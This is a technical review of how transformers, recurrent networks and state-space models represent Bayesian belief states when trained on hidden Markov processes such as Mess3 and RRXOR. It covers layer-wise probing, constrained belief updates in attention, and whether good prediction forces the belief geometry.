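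A transformer doesn't have to overwrite earlier content in its residual stream. Each layer adds to the stream, so old content stays until a later layer cancels it, and the output matrix can ignore whatever it doesn't need. But there is evidence that language models do overwrite earlier content. In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) trained linear probes to identify the previous token from the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. Probe loss rose from 2.16 nats at layer 10 to 3.98 at layer 12, roughly equivalent to going from 9 equally likely candidates to 54.

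Kim also built networks with two separate stacks of layers, one to store context and one to make predictions. In a version with 12 layers in each stack, the probe's loss was only 2.03 at the top of the storage stack but climbed to 4.45 in the prediction stack. Predicting the next token, rather than depth alone, therefore appears to erase the previous one. However, a belief depends on more than the previous token, and natural text has no known belief states to check against.

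### Thirty-six beliefs, eleven predictions

RRXOR has five latent states: one before the first random bit, two before the second (one for each value of the first bit), and two before the exclusive-or (one for each value it can take). A belief is therefore a point in a 4-simplex, the four-dimensional counterpart of the Mess3 triangle.

Only the exclusive-or is predictable, so the probability that the next token is 1 depends on just two of the five coordinates:

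P(1) = 1/2 + (η₄ − η₅)/2

η₄ is the probability that an exclusive-or equal to 1 comes next, and η₅ is the probability that an exclusive-or equal to 0 comes next. The updates produce 36 belief states but only 11 different next-token probabilities, and ten of the belief states have a next-token probability of 1/2.

After either of the contexts 01 and 10, the next token is a 1 with probability 2/3. If a 1 follows, the probability of another 1 is 3/8 when the context was 01 and 5/8 when it was 10. The last layer can represent the two contexts identically, as long as the difference is still available elsewhere in the network when the next token arrives.

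Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on RRXOR with the same design as for Mess3, four layers of width 64, and fitted a separate affine map from each layer's activations to the beliefs. No single layer, including the last, held the belief geometry, but the fit was good when they joined the layers' activations into one vector. In the Mess3 transformer, individual layers held the fractal, and it persisted through to the last one. The theory predicts this persistence because Mess3's next-token probabilities already contain the beliefs.

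In the comparison of distances mentioned earlier, distances between the decoded RRXOR beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² of 0.95, but matched distances between the next-token probabilities with an R² of 0.31. In 75 of the 630 pairs of belief states, the two beliefs differ but give identical next-token probabilities. A network that kept only the next-token probabilities would have placed both beliefs in each of these pairs at the same point.

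The 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks because, like the comparison of angles discussed earlier, it uses points that the regression has already fitted to the true beliefs. The joined probe also has many coefficients for the number of contexts it fits. It has 256 inputs plus a constant, while a window of ten tokens allows only 1,046 different RRXOR contexts. Even 256 random numbers per context would explain about a quarter of the variance in the beliefs. That is far below 0.95, but it means a joined fit needs its own baseline, such as an untrained network with its layers joined in the same way. Shai and colleagues describe their shuffled and held-out controls only for Mess3.

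The failure of the single layers is more informative because, as explained earlier, a probe of a 64-dimensional layer can fit almost any arrangement of 36 separate points perfectly. Each of the four layers must therefore have merged some belief states, scattered contexts that share a belief state, or placed the states in too few dimensions for a linear map to recover the geometry.

### What a joined probe can see

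Concatenating the residual streams from several layers lets a probe recover information that a later layer overwrote. If the stream after layer 3 is s₃ and layer 4 adds an update d₄, the stream after layer 4 is s₃ + d₄. A probe that receives both streams can subtract one from the other to recover d₄, or use s₃ alone. A probe that receives the streams after all four layers has access to the stream after layer 1 and to the separate updates from layers 2, 3 and 4.

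No single operation in the transformer reads the streams from all the layers together. A later token's second layer can read s₁, its third layer can read s₂, and its fourth can read s₃. Together these layers can use all three streams, so a belief spread over several layers is still useful to the network, even if it never appears complete in one place. No later token can read the stream after layer 4, so concatenating the token embedding with the streams after layers 1 to 3, and leaving out the fourth, would be a better test of what a position makes available to later tokens.

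A transformer can also go back to earlier tokens. After 01, it still has access to the positions of both the 0 and the 1, so it could work out their order again when needed. Shai and colleagues therefore only hypothesize that an optimal transformer must hold the whole belief across its layers at each position. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR without representing the beliefs linearly.

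Changing a transformer's training can push it towards a single complete summary of the history. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds an objective in which the network predicts its own next latent vector, so that this vector becomes a sufficient statistic, which predicts the future as well as the full history does. A sufficient statistic need not have the belief geometry, since any one-to-one scrambling of the beliefs is also sufficient. Shai and colleagues predict that training on several future tokens at once should leave the required beliefs unchanged but alter how they spread across the layers.

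### What recurrent networks carry

In a stack of four recurrent layers, each layer receives the current output of the layer below and its own hidden state from the previous step. The network cannot reread earlier tokens, so the four hidden states together must hold all its information about the past. If the network predicts optimally, they must jointly contain all the information in the belief, but no single one has to. For example, the first layer could count tokens while the fourth only turns the counts into predictions.

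Joining the layers is natural for a plain recurrent network or a GRU, because the joined vector is the full state that the network carries forward. In a transformer, joining the layers instead collects vectors that the network never has to compress into one state.

An LSTM complicates this because each layer also has a cell state. The hidden state is a filtered copy of the cell state, so when a gate is nearly closed, the cell state can hold a value that barely shows in the hidden state. Riechers and colleagues describe a joined vector of four times 64 numbers for every architecture, which is long enough for the LSTM's hidden states but not for its cell states too. Their LSTMs passed anyway, but if one had failed, the missing beliefs could still have been in its cell states.

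Mamba carries information from one position to the next in each layer's recurrent state and in the last few inputs to a short convolution. It doesn't pass the residual stream directly to the next position, so probing that stream, as one would in a transformer, shows what the network has computed at that position but not necessarily all the information it has stored.

### Layer by layer in the 2025 networks

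For the Bloch Walk, Riechers and colleagues plot the probe's error at each stage of the transformer and the LSTM. In both networks, the error is higher at the start and after the first layer, then falls towards the third and fourth. The probe fits particularly well when it uses the joined layers. The chart again scales each error to that network's error before training, so it doesn't show which architecture is more accurate at a given layer.

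They suggest that early layers may pick up local patterns, which deeper layers combine into the full geometry. That is plausible, but the Bloch Walk can't test whether the last layer would keep beliefs that prediction didn't require, because predicting this process well requires the disc at the output.

FRDN is the stronger test because of its next-token degeneracy. The published FRDN fits use all the layers joined together, so they show that each of the four networks holds the information, but not in which layers. Fitting each layer separately could show this. The probability of an *a* is 0.75 after two *b*'s and 0.76 after five, so a transformer's last layer could give those two contexts nearly the same representation. A recurrent network's top layer could do the same if lower layers kept the count of *b*'s, but it could also keep the count itself, because its hidden state is carried over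 to the next step. A bad single-layer fit would be strong evidence that the layer had lost some of the information. A good fit would be little evidence of how the beliefs are arranged, because there are only 16 of them in 64 dimensions. SimplexAI's collection includes the trained networks, so the experiment would need no new training.

### Single layers in large language models

In language models, beliefs can be decoded well from a single layer even when next-token probabilities are not enough. The spread across layers seen with RRXOR therefore doesn't occur in every such case. Balcells and colleagues probed one layer at a time in six models, each of which saw 20,000 tokens from a hidden Markov model in its prompt. The share of variance explained on held-out tokens rose in the early to middle layers and then stayed high. The best layer reached between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model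 and the process. This range includes results for Wing and Strata, the two families mentioned earlier for which next-token probabilities can't account for the decoded beliefs.

The width of the residual stream may be part of the explanation. Qwen3.5-9B's stream has 4,096 numbers at each position, 64 times as many as the RRXOR transformer's, so there is less need to remove old content to fit new content. The processes and the training also differ, so this remains a guess.

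Balcells and colleagues also edited the beliefs at one layer and checked which next-token log-probabilities later layers contained. Edits made beyond roughly the first third of the network usually persisted in later layers. After earlier edits, later layers often restored the original values, as expected if those layers can recompute the belief from tokens that the edit left in place. The Gemma models did not show the same pattern. Edits changed the model's output most effectively in the final third. Beliefs are therefore readable in some layers where changing them has little lasting effect.

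### Five architectures on parity, permutations and brackets

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) makes the widest comparison of layers across architectures, training four-layer versions of transformers, Mamba, Mamba-2, LSTMs and GRUs on three deterministic tasks. In the first, the network reads bits and outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the second, it reads a series of shuffles of three objects, each one of two kinds, and outputs which of the six possible arrangements results. In the third, it reads two types of brackets and outputs how many are open, up to ten.

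These tasks show the layers at which a linear probe can read the state in each architecture. They can't test belief geometry, because the correct state is always certain. The networks also learned to output that state directly instead of predicting the next token. The table gives the probe's accuracy after layers 1, 2 and 3, averaged over four seeds and rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

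| Architecture | Parity | Permutations | Bracket depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.11, 0.39, 0.66 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.46 | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mamba | 0.11, 0.21, 0.45 | 0.17, 0.30, 0.56 | 0.81, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.11, 0.23, 0.43 | 0.18, 0.28, 0.44 | 0.83, 1.00, 1.00 |
| LSTM | 0.10, 0.14, 0.20 | 0.14, 0.19, 0.26 | 0.73, 1.00, 1.00 |
| GRU | 0.43, 0.52, 0.82 | 0.24, 0.31, 0.84 | 0.94, 1.00, 1.00 |

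After layer 4, every score is at least 0.91, which follows from the networks' accuracy, since the output comes from that layer.

The layer at which the belief geometry becomes readable depends more on the task than on the architecture. All five architectures make bracket depth readable by the second layer, probably because depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. Parity and permutations mostly become readable only at the last layer. Results also vary by seed. On parity, the transformers' scores after layer 3 ranged from 0.27 to 0.95 across seeds. The GRU's average after layer 1 is high because one seed scored 1.0 there, while the other three scored between 0.21 and 0.25.

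The LSTM remained 100% accurate on parity for sequences three times as long as those in training, so it must carry the parity forward. Yet a linear probe finds little of it after layer 3. The fourth layer probably carries it in its own hidden or cell state. Recurrent networks differ from transformers in this respect, because a transformer's last layer cannot carry information forward.

Jiang recorded the residual stream after each layer in all five architectures. This was possible for the LSTMs and GRUs because, unlike standard stacks, they had residual connections. Mamba took some care because its code returns a layer's output and the earlier stream separately. Saving only the earlier stream gives the residual stream from one layer too early, and at either end of a pretrained Mamba, that vector and the correct one differ by more than 90% of their length. This error could easily be mistaken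 for a difference between architectures.

Changing only the training target also affected whether a probe could detect the information. In networks trained to report the type of the innermost open bracket, a probe for that type scored 0.96 after layer 3 of the transformer and 0.80 in Mamba, where guessing gives 0.5. In networks trained on the same brackets to report only their depth, the probe scored 0.54 and 0.50, respectively. Bracket type never affects depth, so the depth task does not require it. Jiang did not find this contrast in language models with 1.4 billion parameters.

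The layer where a probe reads the state most accurately is not necessarily the one the network relies on most. In a pretrained Mamba with 24 layers, adapted to the bracket task, the probe was most accurate at the last layer. Deleting the probe's direction there reduced the network's above-chance accuracy by less than 1%, but the same operation four layers earlier reduced it by 46%. These results still don't show where the information is held, because a newly fitted probe could read the state even after the deletions.

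### Same information, different places

A probe fitted to all layers joined together would score about 1.0 on all four GRU seeds, although one network has the parity in its first layer and the others build it up much later. The sixteen networks from 2025 could differ in the same way. For example, a transformer could hold one coordinate of the belief in layer 2 and another in layer 4 while a GRU held both in layer 1, and the joined fit would be equally good. "The same geometry" then means only that one affine map from the whole network recovers the beliefs, even if no single vector that the network uses contains the full geometry.

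Fitting a probe to the joined layers is a reasonable standard for recurrent networks, since their joined hidden states are the network's memory. It is a looser standard for transformers. A stricter comparison would report every layer as well as the joined fit, along with the smallest set of layers that reaches the same held-out error. It would also give each architecture's probe the same number of inputs and compare the networks at equal prediction loss. This last condition mattered in Jiang's comparison of the 1.4-billion-parameter models, where an apparent difference between Pythia, a transformer, and Mamba disappeared when the probes used checkpoints that had reached the same accuracy target.

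## Do networks with the same belief geometry compute it in the same way?

A recurrent network can compute each belief as Bayes' rule does, from the previous belief and the new token. A one-layer transformer can't, because its attention reads earlier positions only as they entered the layer. It has to compute each belief from all the tokens so far. If the two networks have the same belief geometry, they must have computed it differently.

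### Adding up separate corrections

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* derives what attention can do instead in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Attention gives the current position a weighted sum of vectors, one from each position so far, with positive weights that add up to one. A feedforward network then transforms the result at each position separately.

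The vector that a position contributes, called its value vector, can depend only on the token there and on where it stands. Attention can therefore add up what individual tokens suggest, but one token can't change what another contributes. Piotrowski and colleagues rewrote the belief update to respect this limit. Their constrained belief starts at the stationary belief π and adds a separate correction for each token:

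r = π + Σ_s [Pr(latent state now | token at position s) − π]

Each term is the belief of an observer who saw only that one token, minus π. Older tokens count for less because the latent state may have changed since. In Mess3 it stays put with probability 1 − 2x and moves to each of the other two states with probability x, so every step multiplies any departure from π by (1 − 2x) − x, or 1 − 3x. If b(z) is the belief just after seeing token z alone, then at position d

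r = π + Σ_s (1 − 3x)^(d−s) × (b(z_s) − π)

With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the factor is 0.55. If the tokens are a and then b, the belief after a alone is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), a correction of (0.267, −0.133, −0.133) to the uniform belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). One step later, this correction has shrunk to (0.147, −0.073, −0.073), and b contributes a new correction of (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133). Adding both to the uniform belief gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), while exact updating gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

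| Context | Sum of corrections | Exact belief |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) | (0.600, 0.200, 0.200) |
| aa | (0.747, 0.127, 0.127) | (0.735, 0.133, 0.133) |
| ab | (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) | (0.316, 0.513, 0.171) |
| a long run of a's | (0.926, 0.037, 0.037) | (0.818, 0.091, 0.091) |
| a long run of a's, then b | (0.526, 0.437, 0.037) | (0.429, 0.429, 0.143) |

The sum overstates confidence after a run of a's because it counts each a as new evidence, even though a second a adds little information to the first. It also underweights the b that ends the run.

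The February 2025 version of the paper writes each correction with a matrix whose rows are normalised separately. Taken literally, this leaves out the token's information about the previous latent state, and for a, b it gives (0.343, 0.470, 0.187). The general formula in the appendix gives the numbers in the table. For Mess3, the two formulas produce the same figure, except that one is shrunk to 71% of the other's size around the centre of the triangle. The two figures are equivalent under an affine comparison, so the argument holds with either formula.

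### How well trained weights match

Piotrowski and colleagues trained a separate transformer on about 15 million tokens for each pair of Mess3 parameters, then ran every sequence of up to ten tokens through it. The formula predicts that attention to an earlier token is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each additional step of distance, whatever the tokens are. For x = 0.15, the trained attention weights followed this pattern closely and hardly depended on the tokens. The value vectors formed three clusters, one for each token, pointing towards the corners of a triangle.

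The theory also predicts the lengths of these vectors. Each token contributes its value vector multiplied by its attention weight, so a position that receives unusually high attention needs a shorter vector. The first position received more attention than the others, and its value vector was correspondingly shorter.

One prediction failed, and Piotrowski and colleagues don't know why. The current token contributes partly through its embedding, the vector that represents it when it enters the network, and the theory predicts that vector's length and direction. At the first two positions, the embeddings lay along the predicted line but pointed the opposite way.

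They looked for the figures with principal component analysis, which doesn't use the true beliefs. This is an advantage over an affine probe, which is fitted to those beliefs. It also indicates how much of the activity the figure could account for. With α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the first two components held 89% of the variance after attention and 77% at the end of the layer, so a flat figure can't explain all of the structure.

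After attention, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the constrained beliefs rather than the true ones. After the feedforward network, they resembled the true belief geometry. The feedforward network has to stretch some regions and compress others, and unlike attention, this step has no formula.

Bending the sum can't always be enough. After a long run of b's followed by abbba, the sum puts the second latent state slightly ahead of the first, 0.489 to 0.474, but the exact belief has the first ahead, 0.440 to 0.416. Swapping a and b throughout the context reverses the order of the states in both the sum and the exact belief. The sums for the two contexts are only about 0.02 apart, so the feedforward network would have to reverse the order of two nearby points. It could do this if the activations also kept a separate record of the latest token. Otherwise, a small error would remain.

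The constrained beliefs matched the activations most closely for α between 0.2 and 0.6. Deviations grew gradually outside that range, which excludes the usual setting of α = 0.85. With α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, the sum after aa is (1.29, −0.14, −0.14), which isn't a probability distribution. A network can store such a point, but the feedforward network would then have to bend the geometry far more, and training might find a better compromise.

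An ordinary affine probe could easily miss the difference between the two figures. For contexts of two tokens with α = 0.6 and x = 0.15, the best affine map from the sums to the exact beliefs explains 99% of the variance. A network that has added its corrections but not yet transformed them nonlinearly could therefore still produce an R² of 0.99. Distinguishing the two figures requires comparing the remaining errors.

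### When the factor turns negative

If x is above 1/3, 1 − 3x is negative and the latent state is more likely to move to any particular other state than to stay where it is. Evidence that the process was in the first latent state one step ago is then evidence against its being there now, while evidence that it was there two steps ago is evidence in favour. At x = 0.5, the latent state changes at every step, and the correction for a token should be multiplied by 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on at successive steps.

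A single attention head can't make a token's contribution reverse direction with each step of distance, because attention weights are never negative and the token's value vector is the same for every later position. Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers with one head learned an incomplete belief geometry in this range and predicted worse, while those with two heads learned the correct geometry. One head handled tokens an even number of steps back and the other handled tokens an odd number of steps back, with value vectors pointing in opposite directions.

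A plain recurrent network avoids this difficulty because it can multiply its hidden state by a negative number. In the standard version of Mamba, the factors that shrink the state lie between 0 and 1, so the recurrence in a single layer can't alternate in sign either. Mamba's short convolution could handle the last few tokens, though. Mess3 with x = 0.5 would be an easy way to test whether limits on computation affect the geometry, since a transformer with one head should fail where a GRU of similar size succeeds.

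### Deeper transformers

The version published at ICML in 2025 extends the analysis from single-layer transformers to those with several layers, where later layers refine the constrained beliefs that the first attention layer produces. The detailed predictions for weights and vectors still concern the first layer, and Piotrowski and colleagues note that they break down when that layer has many heads. The transformers in the sixteen-network comparison had four layers with four heads each, so their agreement with the recurrent networks doesn't show that the transformers add corrections in this simple way.

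For some processes, summing a separate correction for each token doesn't work. In RRXOR, every token is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at each point of the cycle if nothing else is known. A single 1 therefore doesn't reveal where in the cycle the process is, and one step later it gives no information about the latent state. Every correction except the latest token's is zero. But two bits together determine their exclusive-or, so a transformer has to combine tokens with each other before they are informative, which the sum can't do. This may be part of the reason that no single layer of the RRXOR transformer held the belief geometry.

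With enough layers, a transformer can do better by using a window of recent tokens. Hao, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* that a window is enough when the tokens are informative, meaning that if two beliefs differ by some amount, the token probabilities they imply differ by at least γ times that amount. A predictor that uses only the last L tokens then comes within ε of the prediction from the full history on average, where L is of order γ^(−4) log(d/ε) and d is the rank of the latent-state transitions. A transformer with about ln L + T layers can approximate that predictor. Its lower layers collect the window, and the error from finite depth shrinks exponentially as T/L grows.

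For Mess3, γ is about 0.78 when α = 0.85 and 0.4 when α = 0.6, so γ^(−4) is about 2.8 and 39, respectively. The bound is loose because the window it requires keeps growing as α approaches 1/3, even though at α = 1/3 the tokens carry no information about the latent state and there is no need to remember them.

This proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. Hao and colleagues also trained a 16-layer transformer on a mixture of hidden Markov models and tested which earlier tokens they could identify from each layer. For every distance, accuracy rose and then fell with depth, and it peaked in higher layers for tokens further back. This pattern fits a network that gathers nearby tokens first, then more distant ones, and then replaces them with something more abstract, rather than one that passes a belief from each position to the next.

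The evidence from large language models is more indirect because ordinary text has no known belief states. *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025) interprets the constrained-update theory as predicting that attention patterns settle early while value vectors carry finer refinements. It reports structure resembling belief states mainly in the value vectors of the final attention layer. Architecture affected how attention narrowed with depth more than it affected this structure.

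### Recurrent networks can differ too

Recurrent networks don't have to follow Bayes' rule step by step just because they can. The constrained belief is itself a simple recurrence:

r_new − π = (1 − 3x)(r_old − π) + (b(z) − π)

A linear recurrent layer could represent exactly the geometry that attention builds, and a later layer could warp it into the true belief geometry. A state-space model might therefore compute the geometry more like a transformer than like a GRU. Even a plain recurrent network can't apply the exact belief update directly, because a new token only adds a vector inside the activation function and doesn't determine the matrix that multiplies the hidden state. The network has to approximate multiplication by a token-dependent matrix, and there may be several ways to do that.

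The largest comparison of computations in recurrent networks predates the work on belief geometry. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used four architectures: plain recurrent networks, GRUs, LSTMs and a simpler gated design. They also varied the activation function (two options), network size (three) and regularisation strength (four), and trained each combination with 30 seeds.

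They used SVCCA to compare the networks' geometry, and fixed points to compare their computation. A fixed point is a state that a network's update leaves unchanged while its input stays constant. Near a fixed point the update is almost linear, so one can work out whether nearby states drift towards it, drift away or circle around it.

In one task, the network had to remember the last nonzero value, 1 or −1, on each of three inputs. There are eight combinations, and a typical network stored them as eight stable fixed points at the corners of a rough cube. Unstable fixed points between the corners steered the state from one corner to another when an input changed. Maheswaranathan and colleagues made a graph for each network showing which fixed points lead to which. The graphs were very similar across architectures, although SVCCA separated the same networks by architecture and by squashing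 function.

The agreement was less complete in a task where the networks had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. All of them stored the running total along a line of approximate fixed points, but the plain networks accumulated it using a single direction of the hidden state, while the gated ones used many. The arrangement of fixed points varied with the activation function but not much with architecture.

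The differences SVCCA found are compatible with a shared affine image. In the memory task, the outputs are a linear readout of the hidden state, so an affine probe would find the same cube in every network that solves the task well. SVCCA similarity can also be a poor guide to function, since some untrained networks scored as more similar to a trained network than two trained networks with different squashing functions were to each other.

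None of the three tasks involves predicting tokens from a hidden Markov model, so the result doesn't establish shared fixed points for beliefs. Under exact updating, if a Mess3 network with α = 0.6 and x = 0.15 reads only a's, its belief should settle at (0.818, 0.091, 0.091), with matching points for b and c. Near that point, each further a shrinks any difference between two beliefs to between 25% and 34% of its size. If a b comes next, a difference between the first two states keeps about 80% of its size. With the linear shortcut, the sum of corrections, a difference always keeps 55% of its size. Measuring these rates in trained GRUs and LSTMs would show whether they follow Bayes' rule or the shortcut.

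### Where the difference would show

On familiar contexts, a good enough approximation gives the same predictions as the exact update. Simplex (2025) expects more generally that the training data largely determine what networks represent and do on data of the same kind, and that architecture starts to matter on data of other kinds. Its experiments include a possible example of different mechanisms producing similar behaviour. When trained on sequences that each came from one of several sources, both transformers and recurrent networks showed sudden drops in loss. In transformers, such drops often accompany induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Recurrent networks have no attention, so they must have learned a different mechanism. Simplex calls this evidence preliminary.

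A natural way to look for a difference is to test the networks on sequences longer than those they were trained on. Agarwal and colleagues did this with transformers trained on 20-symbol sequences, each generated by its own hidden Markov model. They also trained a variant with attention switched off in the top two layers.

| Symbols per sequence | Full transformer, error in bits | No attention in the top two layers, error in bits |
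|---|---|---|
| 20, as in training | 0.000075 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.0125 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 1.79 |

Both networks predict almost perfectly at the training length, but the variant's predictions are useless at 50 symbols. Good predictions in training are therefore weak evidence that a computation will keep working on longer sequences. The variant's reported error of 1.79 bits is odd, because an average that high over all 50 positions would require errors of about 3 bits after the twentieth, more than the 2.32 bits possible with five latent states. Perhaps the figure covers only the late positions, or the network gave probability to other tokens, but the variant fails in either case.

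Agarwal and colleagues go too far in taking the smooth rise in the full transformer's error as strong evidence that the network learned a recursive algorithm that works at any position. The error grows almost 400-fold, and nine layers can't run fifty updates one after another. They could combine the updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, which takes only about six rounds for fifty symbols, but the experiment doesn't show that the network does this. It is also puzzling that the network works past the training length at all, since the paper describes learned embeddings for absolute positions, and training would never have adjusted the embeddings for later positions.

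The error curves for five seeds nearly overlapped at all three lengths, which suggests that those transformers, at least, compute in the same way. Recurrent networks aren't always so consistent outside their training data. In the reward experiments described earlier, GRUs that differed only in seed behaved quite differently from one another when the expected drink never came.

Mess3 is a poor process for testing networks on longer sequences because old tokens soon have little effect. With x = 0.15, a correction from ten steps back has shrunk to 0.25% of its size. FRDN would be much better because its belief turns by the same angle with every b, and the sixteen networks were given runs of at most eight. A recurrent network that had learned the rotation would still predict correctly after the twelfth b, while one that had learned a separate answer for each count would not. The published recurrent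 networks could be tested as they are, but the transformers would probably need retraining with position information that extends beyond eight tokens.

Editing a belief directly would distinguish the computations even on ordinary contexts. If a recurrent network really updates beliefs, then after an experimenter moves its hidden state from one belief to another, its later predictions should match Bayesian updating from the new belief. In a one-layer transformer, the same edit at the end of the layer changes only the prediction at that position, because every later position is computed from the tokens. Deeper transformers fall somewhere in between, which fits what Balcells and colleagues saw in language models, where later layers often undid early edits.

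## Does good prediction force this geometry, or could a network do without it?

Networks that compute beliefs in different ways could still end up with the same geometry if no other arrangement allowed good predictions. Whether good prediction requires the geometry depends on what "having the geometry" means. It can mean that the activations contain the information in the belief state, that an affine map can recover the belief state from them, or that they contain no other information. Optimal prediction forces a recurrent network to keep the information in the belief state, but it doesn't force any network to store it in a form that an affine map can read, or to discard everything else.

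### What a recurrent network has to remember

Shalizi and Crutchfield considered predictors that sort pasts into groups and use only the group to predict the whole future. They proved that if such a predictor does as well as one that uses the full past, each group must lie inside a single causal state, apart from pasts with probability zero. If a group mixed two causal states, the predictor could only use the average of their distributions over futures, and the entropy of that average is higher than the average of their entropies.

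In Zero-One-Random, for example, the contexts 10 and 01 are equally common. After 10, the next two tokens are 01 with probability 1/2, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/4 each, for an entropy of 1.5 bits. After 01, they are 00 or 10 with equal probability, for an entropy of 1 bit. A predictor that distinguishes the contexts therefore has an average loss of at least 1.25 bits over the two tokens, while one that merges them has at least 1.91. The extra 0.66 bits comes entirely from the second token, because the first is equally likely to be 0 or 1 after either context.

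The lemma concerns the whole future, but these networks are trained only on the next token. Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that merging two causal states doesn't worsen prediction if the states differ only beyond the part of the future being predicted. However, Shalizi shows in *Blind Construction of Optimal Nonlinear Recursive Predictors for Discrete Sequences* that if a predictor's state is sufficient for the next token, and its next state depends only on the current state and the new token, then its state is sufficient for the whole future.

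If two contexts lead to the same state, they get the same prediction for the next token. If the same token then follows both, they again share a state, so they also get the same prediction for the token after that, and so on. If all these predictions are correct, the two contexts have the same distribution over futures and therefore belong to the same causal state.

A recurrent network meets the condition by construction, as long as "state" means everything it carries forward, including all its layers and an LSTM's cell states. Riechers made the same argument informally in an interview with Filan (2024) on episode *36* of the podcast AXRP.

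The result covers only predictions that the network has to make. A recurrent network trained on windows of eight tokens has no later predictions to make once it has read the eighth. Yet contexts of eight tokens make up two thirds of the 9,840 Mess3 contexts in the sixteen-network comparison. If the network fully represents the belief states for these contexts, that is probably because it applies the same update at every step, not because the loss requires it.

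The result also assumes exactly optimal prediction, but some distinctions between contexts barely improve prediction. For example, merging the Mess3 contexts *baaa* and *aaaa* with equal weight would raise the next-token loss by only about 0.00001 nats. A network could therefore reach a very low loss without representing the finest levels of the fractal.

### Nothing requires forgetting

Shalizi and Crutchfield's lemma allows a predictor to divide the causal states arbitrarily finely. A network that stored every token separately would satisfy it. Their theorem that causal states are unique applies only to predictors that also use as little memory as possible, and ordinary training does not require this. For example, it does not penalize a recurrent network of width 64 for recording the number of tokens so far alongside its belief state for Mess3.

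This fits the extra dimensions Ehrlich and colleagues found in transformers that predicted about as well as possible. It also means that low loss is no reason to expect two networks' full activations to match. Riechers suggested to Filan that the residual stream is probably a bottleneck in the largest language models, so they would use all of it for beliefs, probably in a compressed form. That would leave less room for other content, but lossy compression could also make the geometry differ between networks.

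### Transformers can look back

A transformer also recursively updates a state, the collection of vectors at all positions so far. Each new token adds one more position and leaves the vectors at earlier positions unchanged. Shalizi's argument therefore applies to the whole collection, but only trivially, because the collection includes the embedding of every token in the context and so distinguishes all contexts even before training.

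By this argument, a single position needs to hold only the next-token prediction, so Shai and colleagues could only hypothesize that each position holds the full belief across its layers.

### Perfect prediction without the geometry

Even where the information has to be present, the loss doesn't determine its form. A recurrent network could store any invertible function of the belief, even a highly nonlinear one. At each step it would invert the function, apply Bayes' rule and apply the function again. Its predictions would be the same in every context as those of a network that stored the belief itself, but an affine probe could fail to recover the belief.

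In a June 2024 hackathon project, *Handcrafting a network to predict next token probabilities for the random-random-xor process*, Rick Goldstein chose a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves RRXOR. According to Shai and colleagues, this transformer solves the task perfectly but doesn't represent the belief geometry linearly. They conclude that linear representation is an empirical finding about transformers trained by gradient descent.

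Shai and colleagues don't describe Goldstein's construction, but a different and very crude design shows that such a network is possible. It is a transformer with one attention head and no normalisation, which reads at most ten tokens. Its attention to position s is proportional to 2^s, so each bit counts twice as much as the one before. After 0110, the weights are 2/30, 4/30, 8/30 and 16/30, and the weighted sum of the bits is 12/30, or 0.4. Adding twice the number of tokens gives 8.4. Each context gets its own number because the sum is the context read as a binary numeral and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

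RRXOR allows 1,046 contexts of up to ten tokens. A feedforward network with about a thousand ReLU units can map the 1,046 numbers representing these contexts to any outputs. It can therefore produce the correct log-odds for the next token, or a very large value where the next token is certain, which brings the transformer's predictions arbitrarily close to optimal.

Across all its layers, this transformer holds only four numbers at each position: the latest token, the position, the weighted sum and the log-odds. No affine map can recover RRXOR's beliefs exactly from these numbers. The beliefs span four dimensions, so the map would have to be invertible, and contexts with the same belief would have the same four numbers, but no two contexts share all four. The fit would also be poor, because a single RRXOR token doesn't reveal where the process is in its cycle, so the first three numbers give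 no linear information about it.

The lookup transformer works only by memorising every context, and the number of units it needs grows by more than half with each extra token. Training is unlikely to find it, but its existence rules out a proof that low loss implies affine readability. It also counts against the suggestion by Shai and colleagues that a model with minimal loss needs as many residual-stream dimensions as the minimal generator has states, since RRXOR's minimal generator has five states and this transformer uses four dimensions. The suggestion could still hold for networks that store belief states linearly.

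Dimension also limits what Goldstein's network can look like. As explained earlier, the probe can nearly always map 36 separate points in 64 dimensions onto any 36 targets. So a transformer can fail the probe on RRXOR only if it uses few dimensions, places its points in a special arrangement, or gives different vectors to contexts that share a belief.

### What the output layer fixes

Good prediction does constrain the last layer. All these networks turn the last layer's vector h into probabilities with one output vector w and one constant c for each token:

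ln P(x) = w_x · h + c_x − ln Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Subtracting the equation for token y from the one for token x removes it:

ln [P(x) / P(y)] = (w_x − w_y) · h + c_x − c_y

If two networks give the same probabilities in every context, the left side is the same for both. With V tokens, there are V − 1 independent equations like this. If the differences between output vectors span every dimension of h in both networks, these equations determine h completely, so an affine map turns one network's last layer into the other's. Such results are called identifiability theorems.

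The condition requires a vocabulary with at least one more token than the last layer has dimensions. A language model with tens of thousands of tokens and a few thousand dimensions can meet it. A network of width 64 would need at least 65 tokens, but the processes in these experiments have between two and four.

| Process | Tokens | Directions of the last layer that the predictions fix | Coordinates in a belief |
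|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Moon | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bloch Walk | 4 | at most 3 | 2 |
| FRDN | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| RRXOR | 2 | 1 | 4 |

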